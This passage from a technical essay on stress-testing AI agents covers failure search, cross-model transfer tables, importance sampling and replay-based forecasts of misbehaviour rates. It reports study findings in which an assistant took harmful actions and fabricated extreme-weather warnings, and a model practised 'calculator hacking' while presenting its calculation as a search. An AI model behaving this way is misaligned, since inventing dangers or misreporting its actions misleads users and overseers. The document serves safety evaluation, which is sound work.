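One study compared a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system it was due to replace. It kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 simulated encounters, 27,000 in all. Only 28 of these paths, from ten encounters, ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots earlier than ACAS X did, and the aircraft avoided each other. ACAS X tends to warn later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves pilots less time to react when an aircraft is climbing that fast.

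The ordinary search had found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, so failures specific to ACAS X were much harder to find. Perhaps most encounters that make ACAS X fail would make TCAS fail too, but the two experiments used different prototypes, and the differential search is a harder task. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17% to 54%, so the 28 paths don't show that it is the worse system. Lee and colleagues searched only for failures specific to ACAS X, and a search for failures specific to TCAS would presumably have found more.

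For the rebooking agent, a shared seed could keep the tool faults the same, but it wouldn't control what the models write, so the tester would have to run both agents several times in each configuration and search for a large difference in f(x). An example would be eight failures in ten runs for the new agent and one in ten for the old.

### A table that measures transfer

Differential search deliberately picks conditions that don't transfer, so its results can't show what share of failures do. That requires a replay table, with a row for each agent that the tester searched on and a column for each agent that the tester then ran the configurations on. With invented failure rates for two versions of the rebooking agent, it might look like this:

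| Found on | Tested on cheap model | Tested on expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 70% | 25% |
| Expensive model | 60% | 65% |
| Random sampling | 4% | 1% |

Every figure has to come from fresh runs, even when the two agents are the same. The random row matters because a weak agent fails in many configurations, regardless of where those configurations came from.

Suppose a run costs 5 cents with the cheap model and $1 with the expensive one. A search of 400 cheap runs costs $20 and finds 20 configurations where the cheap model fails. Running the expensive model once in each costs another $20 and produces five failures on average, for a total cost of $8 per failure. Random sampling on the expensive model would cost $100 per failure. The cheap model is a useful stand-in even though the expensive model passes three-quarters of its runs in these configurations, but searching with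 the cheap model can't find weaknesses that only the expensive model has.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a full table of replay results, though for image detectors rather than agents. The detectors find screws so that a robot can take laptops apart. A search changes the colour of a small patch of the image until the detector misses a screw, misplaces it or mislabels it. The researchers then replayed the changes it found on three detectors, using 25 separate images. The figures in brackets are for random search.

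| Found on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained on screws only) | 42.9% (24.3%) | 16.6% (6.9%) | 0.8% (0.1%) |
| B (screws and other objects) | 29.8% (16.0%) | 37.3% (11.8%) | 2.4% (0.2%) |
| C (also screws in fixtures) | 18.4% (13.2%) | 8.3% (4.4%) | 15.2% (0.7%) |

Guided search beat random search in every cell, so searching against one detector helped somewhat against the others. But transfer depended heavily on direction. Patches found on C, the most robust detector, made A fail more often than they made C itself fail, while those found on A almost never worked on C.

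The percentages cover all the patches that the search returned, including those that failed against the detector it was attacking. Even so, since 42.9% of A's patches defeat A and only 0.8% defeat C, at most about 2% of the patches that defeat A can also defeat C. Three detectors from one institute provide little evidence about language-model agents, but if agents behaved the same way, a weak model would be a poor stand-in for a strong one, and a library built on the strong model would be more useful.

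*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) has a more encouraging result for language-model agents, from a similar table that compares failure predictors instead of configurations. Four models performed the same customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, and the researchers trained a predictor on each model's runs and tested it on the others'. When tested on other models, the predictors had an average AUROC of at least 0.68 in every set of tasks, 0.05 to 0.15 lower than on the model they were trained on. But these predictors need a record of the run, so they can't be used to choose configurations in advance.

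Existing searches could supply most of what a replay table for language-model agents needs. CONTRA's five searches produced about 184 successful configurations. Running each ten times on all five models would take 9,200 runs, compared with about 25,000 for the searches that found nothing.

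## How representative the found failures are

A failure can recur in every new run and on every model tested even if no user ever encounters it. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about ordinary use from such failures.

### Curiosities or warnings

One view is that most worst cases are unrepresentative of normal use. A search with a large enough budget will find failures in almost any agent, so the number it reports depends mainly on the size of that budget. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimising for a behaviour can turn up instances that are "too rare to ever come up in practice".

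Some evidence also suggests that hard cases are a poor guide to everyday failure rates. Williams and colleagues took real prompts that OpenAI had kept because they made earlier models misbehave, and checked whether a new model's results on them predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results predicted the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This figure is a rough guide because it covers chat responses rather than agents and rests on a few dozen comparisons at most.

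Others argue that even very rare failures matter. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Some failures also do so much harm that they matter even if they seldom happen. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. That company shouldn't release a car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles.

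Advocates of worst-case testing also argue that odd cases expose general defects. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues made this argument early on in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They studied agents whose average performance at navigating 3D mazes matched that of people, and searched for failures by changing the structure of the mazes. The agents failed to find the goal even in some surprisingly simple mazes, and the failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different architectures. Ruderman and colleagues concluded that the average score had hidden the agents' failure to generalise.

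The simplicity of the mazes is good evidence for that conclusion, since an agent that gets lost in a simple maze probably lacks a skill it needs elsewhere. The transfer suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one network. Neither finding shows how often an agent would encounter such a maze.

Both views can be right about the same failure, because a configuration usually contains more than the cause of the failure. Suppose a search makes the rebooking agent fail with a shared surname, a short list and six other unusual conditions. If the surname and the short list occur together in 0.1% of bookings, and each of the other six occurs independently in 5%, the full configuration occurs in about one in 64 billion bookings. But if the other six are irrelevant, only the surname and the short list matter, and an airline with a million rebookings a year will get that combination about 1,000 times.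 A tester should therefore remove the irrelevant conditions from a failing configuration before deciding that it is too rare to matter.

### What "75.1% of skills" means

In the main experiment by Nöther and colleagues, the assistant took a harmful action in at least one configuration for 75.1% of skills. A single success was enough for a skill to count, so trying more target actions or searching longer could have raised this percentage but not lowered it.

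The figure also doesn't show how often users would meet such a failure. For a weather skill, CONTRA added a recurring task that checked the forecast for danger signs such as falling pressure, and the assistant issued warnings of extreme weather that it had made up. How often users would get such a warning depends on three quantities that the study didn't measure:

- the share of users who would write a task like this
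- how often the task would run
- how often the assistant would invent a danger when it did

The result refutes the claim that these skills are safe in every benign configuration. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether the assistant should ask before it deletes messages in bulk, but a user can't use it to estimate the chance of losing messages this year.

### Turning search results into a rate

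Importance sampling joins a search to a failure rate. The tester deliberately runs the agent more often in risky conditions, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the extra attention. If Q(x) is the probability that the tester runs configuration x, the weight is

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

and the estimate from n runs is

estimated p = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed.

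In another invented example, the rebooking agent's lookups return short lists in 1% of use. The agent fails 40% of the time with short lists and 0.1% of the time with full ones, so its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.499%. The tester runs the agent 500 times with each kind of list, so Q is one half for both.

| | Short lists | Full lists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use, P | 1% | 99% |
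| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Failures, on average | 200 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Weighted failures | 4.00 | 0.99 |

The weighted failures add up to 4.99, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.499%, the correct rate. Without the weights, the tester would report a failure rate of about 20%, which is 40 times too high.

A single experiment won't give the exact failure rate. There is a 61% chance that it finds no failures with full lists, which gives an estimate of about 0.4%, and a 30% chance that it finds one, which gives about 0.6%. One failure with a full list counts as much as 99 failures with short lists. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 1,000 random runs.

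An equal split isn't the best choice. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when

Q(x) is proportional to √f(x) · P(x)

In the example, this puts 17% of the runs on short lists and 83% on full ones, and cuts the standard error to 0.12 points. Random sampling would need about 3,600 runs, rather than 1,000, to reach the same standard error.

Without the square root, each condition would be sampled in proportion to the failures it causes, f(x) · P(x), and the standard error would be exactly the same as with random sampling. In the example, 80% of the runs would go to short lists, leaving too few to measure the rare failures with full lists. The square root matters because the same configuration can pass on one run and fail on another. If each configuration always gave the same result, f(x) would be 0 or 1 and the root would change nothing.

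The tester doesn't know f(x) in advance, so Uesato and colleagues use their learned failure predictor in its place.

1. Draw a configuration from P and accept it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the agent in the accepted configuration. If it fails, count the failure as 1 divided by that square root.
3. Average these counts over all runs, and multiply by the average square root over many fresh draws from P.

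This works as long as the tester can draw from P(x), even if nobody can write it down. With a perfect predictor for the rebooking agent, the tester would accept 63% of short lists and 3% of full ones. That means about 27 draws for every run, but a draw takes almost no compute.

This weighted method cut the number of runs needed to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three from 11,000 to 750 for the driving agent and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues also used it to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. Random sampling found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the weighted method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random sampling.

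### When the weights go wrong

A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as Q(x) is above zero wherever failures occur in ordinary use. If the tester never runs the rebooking agent with full lists, the estimate converges to 0.4% and leaves out a fifth of the failures, no matter how many runs the tester adds.

Sampling a dangerous condition very rarely is almost as bad. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates short lists as safe, and only one run in 10,000 includes one. An experiment of 1,000 runs then has a 90% chance of including none, and the estimate will be about 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. If one run does include a short list and fails, its weight of 100 adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. Over many experiments the estimates average to the true rate, but almost all of them are badly wrong.

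Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error, because it learned from weaker agents. Their estimates were also stable, which suggests that the predictor hadn't badly undersampled any important kind of failure.

The tester also has to know Q(x), and most guided searches don't provide it. CONTRA's configurations come from a language model that reacts to earlier results, so the chance that it would propose a particular file is hard to calculate. A tester therefore can't reweight CONTRA's results to get a failure rate, but can use them to decide which conditions to run more often, and then draw a separate sample with known probabilities.

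### When nobody knows P

For language-model agents, the harder problem is P(x). A program generates the humanoid's starting poses, so a tester can draw as many as needed. The rebooking agent's conditions come from passengers, airline staff and other companies' servers, so the tester has no equivalent program to draw them from.

Logs are the most direct substitute. If 100 of 10,000 logged lookups returned short lists, their true share is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the failure rate in the example is between 0.42% and 0.58%. These ranges ignore any error in the failure probabilities. If a found condition never occurs in 10,000 logged bookings, it probably makes up less than 0.03% of use, so it adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the failure rate even if the agent always fails under it. This limit holds only while use stays the same.

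When usage changes, a tester can sometimes update the estimate without running the agent again. If a new booking system raises the share of short lists from 1% to 3%, the tester can use the same failure probabilities to calculate a new failure rate of 1.3%. This doesn't work when users start asking for new kinds of tasks. Once staff see that the agent handles simple changes well, they may give it group bookings, which aren't in the logs and have no measured failure probability. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists this kind of adaptation as a major concern for its forecasts.

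### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

A random sample is usually too small to contain the rarest dangerous conditions, but its worst cases may show how quickly risk rises as conditions become rarer. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that each query in a sample produces an unwanted behaviour, which corresponds to f(x). They convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln f)

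According to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about maxima, the highest scores often rise by about the same amount each time the queries become ten times rarer. Jones, Tong and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With invented figures for 1,000 configurations of the rebooking agent, and a line through just two points, the forecast looks like this:

| How rare the configuration is | Failure probability | Score |
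|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% (measured) | −1.53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% (measured) | −1.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% (forecast) | −0.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% (forecast) | −0.24 |

One experiment tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. A second experiment, closer to ordinary use, used system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical advice and asked the model multiple-choice questions about, for example, seeking power. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

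The method needs a random sample from P. The ten worst configurations from a guided search can't replace it, because nobody knows whether they are one-in-a-hundred or one-in-a-billion cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones, and they extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries.

The number of runs needed is another obstacle for agents. Most of the experiments used the probability of a particular answer, taken directly from the model, but estimating an agent's failure probability requires running it repeatedly. At 300 runs per configuration, a sample of 1,000 configurations would take 300,000 runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues suggest reducing this number by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst.

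### Rare failures in a single configuration

An agent can also fail on rare occasions in an ordinary configuration, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of such a failure for a fixed input. They train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

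These weights are hard to control over long runs because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the original is 2% more likely than the copy to choose each of 500 tokens, the weight is about 20,000. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

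They tested only small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The events were features of generated text, such as the presence of certain tokens, rather than failed tasks. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which an airline that rents its model won't have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of training a copy. They spend more of the budget on unfinished outputs that seem to be heading towards the event, but they judge this from the model's internal activations, so their method also needs access to the model's internals.

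### Replaying real usage

A tester with access to real conversations can skip estimating P and replay those conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues did this for releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the hard prompts on the same comparison. OpenAI reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

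The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the real one. If the test system had been a perfect copy, changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. Drift may therefore be manageable between similar releases a few months apart, but these results don't show what would happen if a new model could do something its predecessors couldn't.

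Replay was also no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. It gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Its advantage was clear only where rates changed substantially, where it gave the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases. A forecast is most useful in those cases, but a tester doesn't know in advance which they are.

Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The larger error may still be small enough to tell a common failure from a rare one.

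There is less evidence that replay works for agents. The chat tests regenerated only one response per conversation, while an agent's early actions change what it sees later. Williams and colleagues also replayed internal coding sessions with simulated tools, using the same model that had produced them, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This result supports the simulation but doesn't test whether replay can forecast how a new model will behave.

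Even a large replay misses rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the bias. This would combine replay with failure search, since the logs would supply the real distribution of conversations, P, and a search could help choose the distribution to sample from, Q.

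### What to state about a found failure

A reader can judge how far a found failure reaches only if the tester states how it came about and how common its trigger is. A useful account includes:

- **The search:** the conditions it could vary, the number of runs, including those that passed, and the rule for stopping.
- **The trigger:** the smallest set of conditions that still causes the failure.
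- **The failure probability:** the number of failures in fresh runs, and how the tester checked the verdicts.
- **The share of use:** how often the trigger occurs, with the source and date of the estimate, or a plain statement that nobody knows.
- **The failure rate, if the tester gives one:** the sampling probabilities, the weights and the uncertainty, including how much of the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted failures.

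The entry might include that the rebooking agent changed the wrong booking in 8 of 20 fresh runs with short lists (40%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 64%), and that 100 of 10,000 lookups logged in October returned short lists. A reader could then work out that short lists cause roughly four wrong changes per 1,000 rebookings, and redo the calculation for an airline where short lists are more common.

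An average failure rate can still hide a group of users for whom the agent fails much more often. A tester can therefore add figures for the worst cases, as Rutherford and colleagues do with a measure based on conditional value at risk, a concept from finance. In the example, the rebooking agent fails 40% of the time in the worst 1% of use, 4.1% in the worst 10%, and 0.5% overall.
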